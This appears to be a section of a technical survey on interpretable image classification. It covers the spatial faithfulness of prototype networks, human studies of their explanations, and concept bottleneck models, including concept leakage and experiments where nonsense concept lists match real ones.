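A match's score can depend on pixels outside the box drawn around it, although the box suggests otherwise. The box is drawn around the top 5% of the stretched map. Carmichael and colleagues calculated which pixels can affect a cell's activations and found that, in most of the networks researchers had used for prototypes, every cell depends on the entire photograph. Even in VGG-19, the most local of the original networks, a cell depends on about 70% of the pixels.

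In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested whether distant pixels affect a cell enough to matter. They changed only pixels outside the box, which they drew around the top 10% of values, and chose the changes to weaken the strongest match as much as possible. The score of that match fell by 23.7% on average, and ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. This is a worst case, since ordinary backgrounds are not designed to weaken a match.

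As a simple remedy, the same researchers hid random rectangles in the training photographs and penalised the network if a prototype's similarities changed when they blacked out everything outside the matched area. With this training, the score fell by only 1.7%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at 76.5%.

Carmichael and colleagues instead limit how much of the picture a cell can draw on, by taking activations from an earlier layer. Their network, PixPNet, marks the exact area a cell can draw on rather than a box from a stretched grid. On uncropped photographs, it was 75.3% accurate when cells drew on about 10% of the pixels and 79.8% accurate when they drew on 52%, though a box that covers half the photograph hardly singles out a part. Chen and colleagues' individual networks had scored 72.7–75.7% on uncropped photographs, so the restriction need not make a prototype network less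 accurate than the original.

### Would people notice a wrong label?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people judge a classifier's labels. The study recruited 50 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for each combination of method and task, and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a photograph, a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. For ProtoPNet, they also rated how similar the two patches in each match looked. In the other task, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the correct species, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the results for birds. Its last column covers photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image, and ProtoTree arranges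 prototypes in a decision tree.

| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct choice among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions. That is a poor result for an explanation meant to reveal mistakes, although the gap between correct and wrong predictions was wider for ProtoPNet than for the other three methods. Some wrong predictions may also have been hard to reject because the matched parts really do look alike, as when a classifier confuses two sparrows with nearly identical heads.

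Participants' similarity ratings had no statistically significant relationship with ProtoPNet's scores. Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude that people and the network judge similarity differently, which fits Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. The lack of a significant result is weak evidence on its own, because the reported correlations and p-values are consistent with only ten data points, and a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected.

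*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the study for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale and for hiding the similarity scores, which the network uses to weigh each match. Kim, Meister and colleagues had left the scores out because ProtoPNet's full explanation was so complex. Participants might have rejected more wrong predictions if they had seen that the matches were weak, but the scores would also have given them one more thing to interpret.

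Later studies have mixed results on whether newer prototype methods solve the problem. In *EPIC* (2025), which adds prototype explanations to an already trained classifier, participants recognised correct predictions but still had trouble spotting wrong ones. *InfoDisent* (2024) reports that its participants were less overconfident than random guessing would be.

### Fewer prototypes, or clearer ones

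A full ProtoPNet explanation of one logit on CUB contains 4,000 numbers, a similarity and a weight for each of 2,000 prototypes. PixPNet reduces this to ten numbers by adding up the scores of the species' own prototypes without weights. Other methods share prototypes between species. In the 2025 rerun, ProtoPool used 205 prototypes and was 67.3% accurate, about three points below ProtoPNet. PIP-Net used 858 and reached 74.0%. *ProtoSolo* (2025) activates only one prototype to explain a class.

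A short explanation can still be unclear. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) compares methods by purity, which measures how consistently a prototype falls on the same labelled part of a bird. On test photographs, ProtoPNet scored 0.46, ProtoPool 0.36 and ProtoTree 0.14. Sharing may lower purity because one prototype has to serve several species. But which method looks clearer can depend on the measure. Carmichael and colleagues list a similar one, the share of prototypes that fall on the same part in at least 80% of photographs, and it puts ProtoPool (35.7%) ahead of ProtoPNet (24.9%).

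PIP-Net had by far the highest purity, 0.93. Its training encourages each prototype to match the same part consistently, and it uses a 28-by-28 grid. When Janusz and colleagues gave it a 7-by-7 grid and froze most of the underlying network, its purity fell to 0.34.

### Prototypes for a finished network

Janusz and colleagues' own method, ProtoQuant, leaves the network unchanged except for its last layer, which it replaces. It first learns a list of typical patch activations, called prototypes, much as ACE finds the centres of its groups. It then scores how well each prototype matches the photograph and computes the logits from those scores, using no negative weights. It shows people each prototype as the training patches nearest to it.

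| Underlying network | Pictures | ProtoQuant | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CUB | 82.5% | 84.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | CUB | 87.6% | 88.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | ImageNet | 82.9% | 84.1% |

The ImageNet results are the bigger advance, because earlier prototype networks rarely worked well beyond narrow collections of birds or cars. The CUB result for ConvNeXt-Tiny depends on many prototypes. With only ten per species, accuracy fell to 67.2%, but further training brought it back to 86.1%.

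ProtoQuant is also steadier in Sacha and colleagues' test. Changes outside the box lowered its strongest match by 6.8% with ConvNeXt-Tiny and by 0.07% with a vision transformer. The newer underlying networks may explain part of the improvement, since the 23.7% for ProtoPNet came from a ResNet-34. ProtoQuant's prototypes are about as pure as ProtoPNet's, with scores of 0.47 and 0.46.

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) drops the stored patches. It reserves a fixed number of channels for each species, so three per species would make 600 for CUB. In each cell of the grid, a high value in one channel leaves less for the others, which encourages each channel to specialise in a different part. OPAL then takes each channel's highest value across the grid and compares these values with an ideal pattern for each species, in which that species' channels are equally high and all others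 are zero. A bird therefore fits a species best when all the expected parts are present.

OPAL trains in a single stage, and Carretero and colleagues report that it outperforms both ordinary versions of the same networks and most earlier prototype methods. Its explanation marks the cell where each channel peaked, but no longer shows a remembered bird for comparison. OPAL places the cell in the photograph by simple rescaling, a step that Carmichael and colleagues criticised in ProtoPNet, so pixels outside the marked patch may have influenced the match.

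## Concept bottleneck models that describe birds by named attributes

A concept bottleneck model scores each attribute separately, such as crown colour or bill shape, and predicts the species from those scores alone, whereas a prototype network compares whole patches. Researchers had tried this design on faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed that a modern network can use the design with little loss of accuracy.

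### Two stages, three ways to train them

The first stage, *g*, is a convolutional network that turns a photograph *x* into a list of concept scores. The second stage, *f*, is much simpler and turns the scores into a label:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x))$$

Koh and colleagues build *g* by resizing one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one activation per concept. Their bird model scores 112 yes-or-no attributes from CUB, such as wing colour and bill shape, and its second stage is a weighted sum. Their knee model scores ten signs of osteoarthritis in an X-ray, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Its second stage is a small network that grades the disease from 0 to 3.

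Training requires images with both the correct label *y* and the correct concept values *c*. If $L_C$ measures the error in the concepts and $L_Y$ the error in the label, there are three ways to train the two stages:

- *Independent.* The first stage learns to predict concepts from images by minimising $L_C(g(x), c)$. The second learns to predict labels from the correct concept values by minimising $L_Y(f(c), y)$. The two meet only after training.
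- *Sequential.* The first stage learns as before. The second then learns from the first stage's scores, mistakes included, by minimising $L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$.
- *Joint.* Both stages learn together by minimising $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c)$.

In sequential training, the second stage can learn to rely less on a score that is often wrong. Joint training also adjusts the concept scores themselves to reduce errors in the predicted label. A smaller $\lambda$ puts less weight on whether a score called "black wings" still matches black wings.

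### Goldfinch or warbler?

In an invented example with four attributes and two species, a photograph shows an American goldfinch with its wings in shadow, and the first stage gives "black wings" a score of only 0.1.

| Attribute | Score | Weight for American goldfinch | Weight for yellow warbler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 0.9 | 1 | 5 |
| Black wings | 0.1 | 2 | −2 |
| Black forehead | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
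| Cone-shaped bill | 0.6 | 1 | −1 |

The goldfinch logit is 0.9 + 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 2.7, and the warbler logit is 4.5 − 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 3.2, so the model predicts "yellow warbler". Someone who can recognise a black wing, even without knowing either species, can see that the wing score is wrong and change it from 0.1 to 1. The goldfinch logit then rises to 4.5, the warbler logit falls to 1.4, and the label changes to "American goldfinch".

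TCAV does not allow this kind of correction. Koh and colleagues point out that even if a probe finds a concept in an ordinary network, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only that concept changes.

### What the bottleneck costs, and what corrections gain

| Model | Wrong species (birds) | Root mean square error in the grade (knees) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
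| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not raise the error on the knee task, but it raised the error on the bird task by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. On the knee task, the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. The bird models got about 3% of the attributes wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on the ordinary network.

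*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six bottleneck models with an ordinary ResNet-50. On CUB, the six scored 70–74% and the ResNet-50 scored 73%. On PartImageNet, models have to distinguish 158 classes using 40 labelled parts, and even the correct part labels are enough for an accuracy of only about 12%. The three models that pass on yes-or-no values scored 9–10%, while the three that pass on graded scores reached 71–75%. Most of the higher accuracy must come from leakage, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines as extra information stored in the concept scores.

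Koh and colleagues tested corrections by replacing scores with the recorded concept values, so no radiologist or birdwatcher took part. On the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when all ten were corrected, presumably because its second stage had learned from correct values. But corrections made a joint knee model trained with a $\lambda$ of only 0.01 slightly worse.

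On birds, the researchers corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several groups to make a large difference. Corrections helped the independent model most and did not help the joint model, which was the most accurate without them. One reason may be that the joint model's scores are logits, which have no natural value for "true", so they had to pick an extreme one. A joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections but mislabelled 22.4% of the birds.

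The knee result is more convincing than the bird result because radiologists assessed each X-ray separately, while the bird labels describe the whole species. If most crows in CUB have black wings, Koh and colleagues mark every crow as having them. Each species has its own combination of 112 values, so supplying enough corrections effectively tells the model the species. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic, since real experts make mistakes and birds of one species vary.

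Another experiment tested whether bottlenecks make a model less dependent on backgrounds. Each species was pasted onto one kind of place for training, and the places were shuffled among the species for testing. The ordinary network mislabelled 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck models mislabelled 48–50%. Several species share an attribute such as black wings, so each attribute appeared against several backgrounds in training and the models were less likely to associate it with any one of them.

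### Does the wing score look at the wing?

A model can score a bird's wing correctly using evidence from elsewhere in the image. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made saliency maps for the concept scores instead of the species. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the three kinds of map for "leg color" highlighted the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training.

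The saliency maps are weak evidence, because integrated gradients can trace an object's outline even in a partly randomised network. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspect that existing maps may not suit concept scores. Alshami and colleagues measured how much of a map's strength falls on the correct part of a bird. For the same six models, the share was 26–40% with Grad-CAM and 53–68% with Guided Grad-CAM.

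Hiding the part that an attribute describes tests more directly whether the model relies on that part. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out one part of a bird at a time and measured how much each attribute's score changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hiding the part that an attribute describes changed its score by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. In one photograph, the prediction for tail colour stayed the same after the tail was blacked out.

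The black patch itself may have caused part of both changes. But filling the gap with average colours gave similar results, and a score that depended on the tail should still change more when the tail is hidden than when the forehead is. In everyday scenes, where the concepts were whole objects such as bowls and spoons, hiding the right object had a clearer effect, 0.144 against 0.095.

### When attributes always come together

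Suppose every bird in the training photographs has both a black tail and black wings, or neither. A score for "black tail" that depends only on the wings then makes no mistakes on those photographs, so nothing in training can correct it.

The match doesn't have to be perfect. Raman and colleagues proved a bound for a model that already knows some attributes and has to guess another. Suppose there are *s* clues among the known attributes, such as "black wings" or "no white belly". Each clue is present in at least a share $\beta$ of the pictures, and when it is present, it predicts the unknown attribute wrongly at most a share $\alpha$ of the time. Some predictor that never uses the part itself then has an error of at most

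$$\alpha + (1 - \beta)^s$$

The second term is the chance that no clue is present, if the clues occur independently. With ten clues, each present in 30% of the photographs and wrong 5% of the time, the error bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.08. A tail score could therefore be right about 92% of the time without using any information from the tail.

Species-level labels make this much worse, because they give every photograph of a species the same values for all 112 attributes. A model that recognises a goldfinch by its head can predict the other attributes from the species, including those of legs hidden behind a branch. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that species-level labels match annotators' records for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model that judged each attribute by what is visible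 would therefore score about 82% against the species-level labels. Bottleneck models score about 95%, which they can reach only by predicting attributes typical of the species.

Saralajew and colleagues then built a network in which each attribute's score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so its location is known exactly. They checked how often the patch was near the right part:

| Training labels | Head attributes | Body attributes |
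|---|---|---|
| Same for the whole species | 80% | 18% |
| Separate for each photograph | 59% | 46% |

When trained on species-level labels, the network often used the head to score attributes of the body, wings and tail. Training on labels for each photograph reduced this, although the network still located tail attributes near the tail only 8% of the time. A simple classifier could then name the species from the attribute scores 25% of the time, down from 43% with species-level labels. Even the annotators' labels for each photograph identify the species only 37.5% of the time, partly because each label comes from a single crowd worker and some are wrong.

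Alshami and colleagues tested six models on artificial pictures of birds in which one attribute had been swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28–34% of cases, which is below chance, as would be expected if they had memorised a list of attributes for each species.

The problem also undermines correction by hand, as Saralajew and colleagues explain. If the wing score tracks the head, the second stage has learned to treat it as evidence from the head. Someone who looks at the wing and changes the score then enters a value with a different meaning. The correction in the goldfinch example worked because the weights treated the "black wings" score as evidence about the wings.

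Correlated labels may not be the only cause. In Raman and colleagues' artificial pictures, the shape on the left gave no information about the shape on the right, and the networks scored every shape correctly. Yet specially designed changes to the rest of the picture could shift a shape's score by at least 0.4 on average. These changes had no size limit, so they are a worst case that real photographs are unlikely to contain.

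Concept bottleneck models locate parts much more accurately when they are trained on where each part is. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) describes a model that learns from marked regions as well as attribute labels. For regions smaller than 1% of the image, such as a bird's eye, the model found the right place 83.8% of the time, compared with 38.8–52.1% for three earlier models. But someone has to mark the regions, which adds to the already large amount of labelling required.

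### Millions of labels, or an object detector

*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that a bottleneck model needs a label for every combination of photograph and concept. For CUB, which originally had 312 attributes, that makes about 3.7 million labels. The crowd workers who supplied them were not bird experts, and some called a belly red where others chose "rufous", a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species to remove such noise and make the cheap labels usable, but the resulting labels let a model infer a bird's tail attributes from its head. In medicine the extra cost may be lower, because a doctor already examining an X-ray can note a bone spur at the same time.

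One way to avoid the labels is to write the attributes in words and have CLIP score how well each fits the photograph. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* tested this on CUB. The resulting classifier named the right species 76% of the time, but only 24% of its attribute scores were correct, so a user who read them as a description of the bird would be badly misled.

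*VLG-CBM* (2024) instead uses an object detector that accepts any phrase as its target. A language model writes a list of concepts, and the detector searches the training photographs for each one. This removes concepts that aren't visible in pictures, and the detections become the yes-or-no labels for training the concept scores. The method works with any underlying network, and nobody has to label photographs by hand.

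*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) objects that VLG-CBM's "grounding" applies to the training labels rather than to the model's own predictions. A detector draws a box around a wing, but the box only helps to decide whether the label is yes or no, so it doesn't show that the model's wing score is based on the wing. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, add that the labels depend on the photograph's class. For example, if the detector looks for "black wings" only in photographs of species whose list mentions them, the label partly records the species.

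De Santis and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to extract the concepts a trained network has learned. They show GPT-4.1, a multimodal chatbot, ten images that activate a concept strongly and ten that don't, and it proposes a name. It then marks the concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images, which the researchers spread across classes so that the labels don't favour any class. They train a bottleneck model on these labels. It was more accurate than earlier bottleneck models when all were limited to the same number of concepts per decision. Labelling 1,000 images per concept also costs much less than labelling every image, though the chatbot makes somewhat more mistakes because it is given 25 images at a time.

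Other methods build location into the model. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) lists two. SALF-CBM produces a map for each concept, and DCBM bases its predictions on regions it finds in the image. Alshami and colleagues checked whether the maps for one concept highlight similar-looking things in different photographs. Agreement was low for both methods, especially when the parts were small, so a concept may lack a consistent meaning even if it has a map.

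### Sketching the evidence

Even a correct list of attributes can be hard to use if the reader doesn't know terms such as "lip corner depressor", a facial muscle movement. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) turns concept scores into line drawings. Its main model scores muscle movements, such as a raised inner brow, then uses those scores to label a face with one of six expressions, such as "happy" or "disgusted". It was 82% accurate.

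Grad-CAM then makes a map for each movement, and the maps are combined according to how much each movement matters to the label. SketchXplain extracts fine lines from the photograph, keeps mainly those in the highlighted areas and uses them to place 24 curved strokes. It then adjusts the strokes over 1,000 steps to minimise

$$-\cos(z_s, z_x) - 0.1\cos(z_s, z_y) + 0.01\,\kappa$$

where $z_s$, $z_x$ and $z_y$ are CLIP's vectors for the sketch, the photograph and the predicted label, and $\kappa$ measures how sharply the strokes bend. The result is a smooth drawing that resembles both the face and the label.

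In interviews, 19 people compared the sketches with other pictures of the same faces. Some noticed wrinkles in the sketch that they had missed in the photograph, while others were distracted by faint lines or could not tell where the eyes were looking. In a larger study, 176 people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, then chose the expression it conveyed and the muscle movements they had noticed. At 33 milliseconds, they matched the model's label more often with either SketchXplain's sketches or simple outline drawings than with the photographs. With more time, they did best with the photographs, and they noticed more of the relevant movements in the sketches than in any other kind of picture except the photograph.

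Saliency maps did worst, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage because participants saw the coloured blobs without the face underneath. Maps laid over the photograph did better, though participants still noticed fewer movements with them than with the sketches.

The study measures how quickly a sketch conveys an expression, not how well it explains the classifier. The second term of the formula pulls the drawing towards the predicted label for most of the process. If the model wrongly labelled a face "happy", the sketch might look happier than the face does, and participants would get credit for agreeing with the model. Zhang and colleagues describe the sketches as a rationalisation that goes beyond the original model, and did not test whether people could spot the model's mistakes.

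They also tested sketches drawn over photographs of skin lesions with ten people who had no medical training. The model scored asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. Participants found that broken lines drew attention to an irregular border, but one said the drawing took longer to understand than a plain outline. The researchers collected comments and did not count correct diagnoses. Neither study compared the sketches with a written list of the concepts, so it remains unknown whether sketches explain a label any better than words do.

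## Nonsense words that work as well as real concepts

A concept bottleneck model computes its label from named concepts, but it can still be accurate even when those concepts are nonsense. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested several lists of concepts on 100 ImageNet classes. One list consisted of random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and another came from Wikipedia's page on Roman law and included "jurisprudentes" and "magistrate". The model was over 85% accurate with either list, compared with 91.3% for a classifier trained directly on the same network's activations, without concepts.

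Nonsense words did almost as well as sensible concepts. When a model lists "whiskers" and "fur" as reasons that a picture shows a cat, most people would believe the explanation, although it may be no better founded than one from the same kind of model that lists "jurisprudentes", which nobody would believe.

### Lists written by a language model

The bird photographs in CUB come with attribute labels, but most photographs don't. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) introduced LF-CBM, which doesn't need them. GPT-3, a language model, writes a list of concepts from the class names. A concept's score for a photograph is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the two. To use a network other than CLIP, LF-CBM trains a layer that computes roughly the same scores from that network's activations.

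The raw lists need cleaning. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the steps for a set of chest X-rays, with GPT-4o as the language model and a version of CLIP trained on medical images. The researchers discard concepts longer than 50 characters and concepts whose similarity to a class name or to another concept is above 0.9. They also discard any concept whose similarity to every training image is below 0.2, since it probably doesn't appear in the collection. Finally, they split each concept's similarities to the images into a high and a low group to get yes-or-no labels.

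The check against class names is necessary because a concept that repeats the class name explains nothing. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) compared GPT-3's concepts with human-written text from Wikipedia and WordNet, a database of word meanings. With plenty of training photographs, classifiers using the human text were more accurate by less than 1% on average. However, the human text's CLIP vectors were more similar to those of the class names, so the text was partly repeating those names.

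GPT-3 can also leave out important concepts, and its list varies from one attempt to the next. CLIP is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* recommends using human labels if they exist. De Santis and colleagues found that lists for skin lesions often included concepts that no photograph can show, such as "warm to the touch".

### Two matrices that become one

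Poor lists don't explain why random strings work. The reason is that both stages of these models are linear, meaning that they compute only weighted sums. Let *a* be the network's activations for a picture. The matrix $W_c$ turns them into concept scores, and the matrix $W_f$ turns the scores into logits:

$$\text{logits} = W_f\,(W_c\, a) = (W_f W_c)\, a = W a$$

The two matrices multiply to give a single matrix *W*, so the model can compute the same logits as a linear classifier without concepts.

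Suppose a layer has two activations, and the best classifier without concepts computes a zebra logit of $3a_1 + a_2$ and a cab logit of $2a_2$. Suppose also that the score for "hboxpfschan" happens to be $a_1 + a_2$ and the score for "yeoxs" happens to be $a_1 - a_2$. The last layer can then reproduce the original classifier exactly:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{W_f}\ \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{W_c} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}}_{W}$$

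A picture with activations (2, 1) scores 3 for "hboxpfschan" and 1 for "yeoxs". The zebra logit is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and the cab logit is 3 − 1 = 2, and both are the same as without concepts. If the concepts were "striped" and "wheels" instead, $W_c$ would contain different numbers, but training could adjust $W_f$ to keep the product of the two matrices the same.

Having fewer concepts than activations does limit which classifiers the concepts can reproduce. If "hboxpfschan" is the only concept, pictures with activations (2, 1) and (0, 3) both score 3, so they must get the same logits. But the original classifier labels the first "zebra", with logits of 7 and 2, and the second "cab", with logits of 3 and 6.

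Tapli and colleagues had no such limit. They used 2,500 random strings, more than the 2,048 activations in the last layer of a ResNet-50 before the logits. De Santis and colleagues cite studies in which about half as many concepts as activations preserved the original accuracy, so somewhat fewer strings might have been enough.

A sparsity penalty also imposes a limit, by pushing most of the weights in $W_f$ to zero. If each logit in the example could use only one concept, the nonsense words could not produce the cab logit, $2a_2$, because neither of their scores is a multiple of $a_2$. If "wheels" had a score of $a_2$, a single weight of 2 would be enough. Under a strict limit, concepts that match what the classifier needs therefore do better than nonsense. A weak penalty is not enough, since Tapli and colleagues' models already had one.

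### A non-linear repair

Tapli and colleagues propose computing the concept scores with two layers and setting negative values between them to zero, which keeps the whole model from reducing to one matrix. With this change, replacing sensible concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on the 100 classes by roughly 25 percentage points, and the results varied much more from run to run.

The change also lowers accuracy when the concepts are sensible, from 88.0% to 82.3%. Training the last layer to match the logits of a classifier without concepts raised it to about 85.5%.

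A drop of 25 points from there still leaves the random strings at about 60% accuracy, compared with 1% for guessing. The repair makes the choice of concepts matter, but it doesn't force the model to use their meaning. An image-text model gives every string a vector, even a meaningless one, and photographs of zebras and cabs will usually differ in how similar they are to it. Thousands of such differences together can identify a class. Tapli and colleagues call for further tests of whether their models carry information about the label outside the stated concepts.

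### Scoring a list before training

The same researchers propose a test that could reject a bad list before anyone trains a model on it. An image-text model scores every concept for a photograph, and the softmax turns the 100 highest scores into shares $p_k$ that add up to 1. The test then computes their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is low if a few concepts stand out and high if all are about equally strong. The idea is that a photograph of a zebra should match "striped" much better than most other concepts on a good list, but match every term on a list from Roman law about equally badly.

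With the image-text model SAIL, the average entropy for the 100 ImageNet classes was 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. About 39 equally strong concepts would give an entropy of 3.66, and about 90 would give 4.50.

Tapli and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that the test clearly separates relevant from irrelevant lists with every image-text model they tried. With CLIP, GPT-3's concepts and the Roman law list nearly tied on the ImageNet classes, scoring 4.479 and 4.480, where lower is better. On birds, the Roman law list beat the real attributes, with 4.422 against 4.456. It also narrowly beat GPT-3's concepts on photographs of scenes. This is a serious weakness because many bottleneck models use CLIP.

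In another trial, the researchers mixed bird attributes with random words and used entropy to decide which to remove. More than four-fifths of the removed concepts were real attributes. They also recommend training the same model on a nonsense list and comparing the accuracy, which takes longer but is more convincing.

### Information in the decimals

In nonlinear models, concept scores can also carry information beyond the concepts themselves, which is called leakage. Suppose a bird model counts any "black wings" score above 0.5 as a yes. It could score goldfinches 0.90 and other black-winged birds 0.95. It would make no mistakes about wings, but the last layer could use the difference in scores to identify goldfinches.

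Parisini and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model's concepts describe only the tumour sample. Training may then store signs of spread in the score for tumour grade, which should describe how aggressive the cells look. If a doctor corrects the grade, the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

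Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label *y*, and the mutual information $I(c, y)$ is the amount of that uncertainty that disappears once someone knows *c*. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the uncertainty that *c* removes, $R(c) = I(c, y)/H(y)$. If $c_i$ is the true value of concept *i* and $\hat{c}_i$ is the model's score, the concepts-task leakage (CTL) is

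$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\{R(\hat{c}_i) - R(c_i),\ 0\}$$

The CTL is how much more information the score contains about the label than the concept itself does. For example, the uncertainty between two equally common species is 1 bit. If knowing whether the wings are black removes 0.3 bits of that uncertainty and the model's wing score removes 0.8, the CTL is 0.5 bits.

The interconcept leakage (ICL) makes a similar comparison for pairs of concepts. It measures how closely two quantities *s* and *t* are related by $Q(s, t) = I(s, t)/\sqrt{H(s)\,H(t)}$, the information they share relative to their own uncertainty:

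$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{Q(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - Q(c_i, c_j),\ 0\}$$

The ICL for a pair of concepts is positive if, for instance, the scores for black wings and black tail are more closely related than the features themselves are in the photographs. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of concepts.

Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of coloured shapes, and both got every concept and every label right. The researchers then replaced all the concept scores with the correct values. One model did as well as a last layer trained on the correct values, while the other scored 67 percentage points lower. The model that fell short had higher CTL and ICL scores.

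Across eight datasets, the correlation with this kind of failure ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL, and from −0.06 to 0.82 for an earlier measure. Leakage usually increased when training put little weight on the concepts, when the list lacked concepts the task required, or when the last layer was too simple for the task. It also increased when the scores were logits instead of probabilities, because logits can carry more extra information.

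A low leakage score doesn't prove that the concepts explain the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both leakage measures for four kinds of model, and one of them, ECBM, scored almost zero on both because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. The measures also require the true value of each concept, which models like LF-CBM usually lack. They use concept scores only singly or in pairs, so they may understate information spread thinly over thousands of scores, as with the random strings.

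### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards a score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

They add the missing penalty, which for a yes-or-no concept is essentially the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. A score that varies among black-winged birds is then penalised, even if it is always high. The model also adds random noise to the scores during training, which makes small differences between them harder to use.

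To test this, the researchers left some attributes off the concept list and checked whether the scores still contained information about them. The table shows how much the scores reduced uncertainty about these attributes once the listed concepts were known. "Minimal" is their model with the strongest penalty.

| Pictures | Hidden information, standard bottleneck | Hidden information, minimal | Accuracy, standard bottleneck | Accuracy, minimal |
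|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Coloured shapes (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

On the artificial pictures, the penalty removed all the hidden information, and accuracy collapsed. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this drop is not a bad thing, because it means the model relies less on information outside the concepts. The standard models' nearly perfect accuracy depended on such information, so their concept scores could not explain it. But on real photographs, the penalty removed much less, especially for CIFAR-10.

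A simpler remedy is to round the scores to 0 or 1, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does for the input to its last layer. Rounding removes the decimals but doesn't guarantee that a "yes" means the named concept is present. Seven yes-or-no answers allow 128 combinations, which is in principle enough to identify each of 100 classes, whatever the seven concepts are called.

### The case for some leakage

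*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If a list for animals lacks "scales", a model without leakage will have trouble recognising reptiles, and few people would use it.

"Benign leakage", as Espinosa Zarlenga defines it, meets two conditions. The concept representations must contain the information about the label that the listed concepts lack. They must also keep the information about each concept in a separate part, so that someone can correct the concept without disturbing the rest. To encourage this, training adds a penalty for wrong labels after someone has corrected all the concepts:

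$$L_{\text{int}} = L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid c)),\, y\big)$$

Here $g(x \mid c)$ stands for the concept representations of image *x* after setting every concept to its correct value *c*, and *f* computes the label from them.

Espinosa Zarlenga trained two bird models on only 22 of CUB's 112 attributes. The first predicted the species from those attributes alone and was right 47.6% of the time. The second could also use 500 unnamed activations and was right 73.3% of the time. Both recognised the attributes about equally well, and the second model remained more accurate when someone corrected their attribute predictions.

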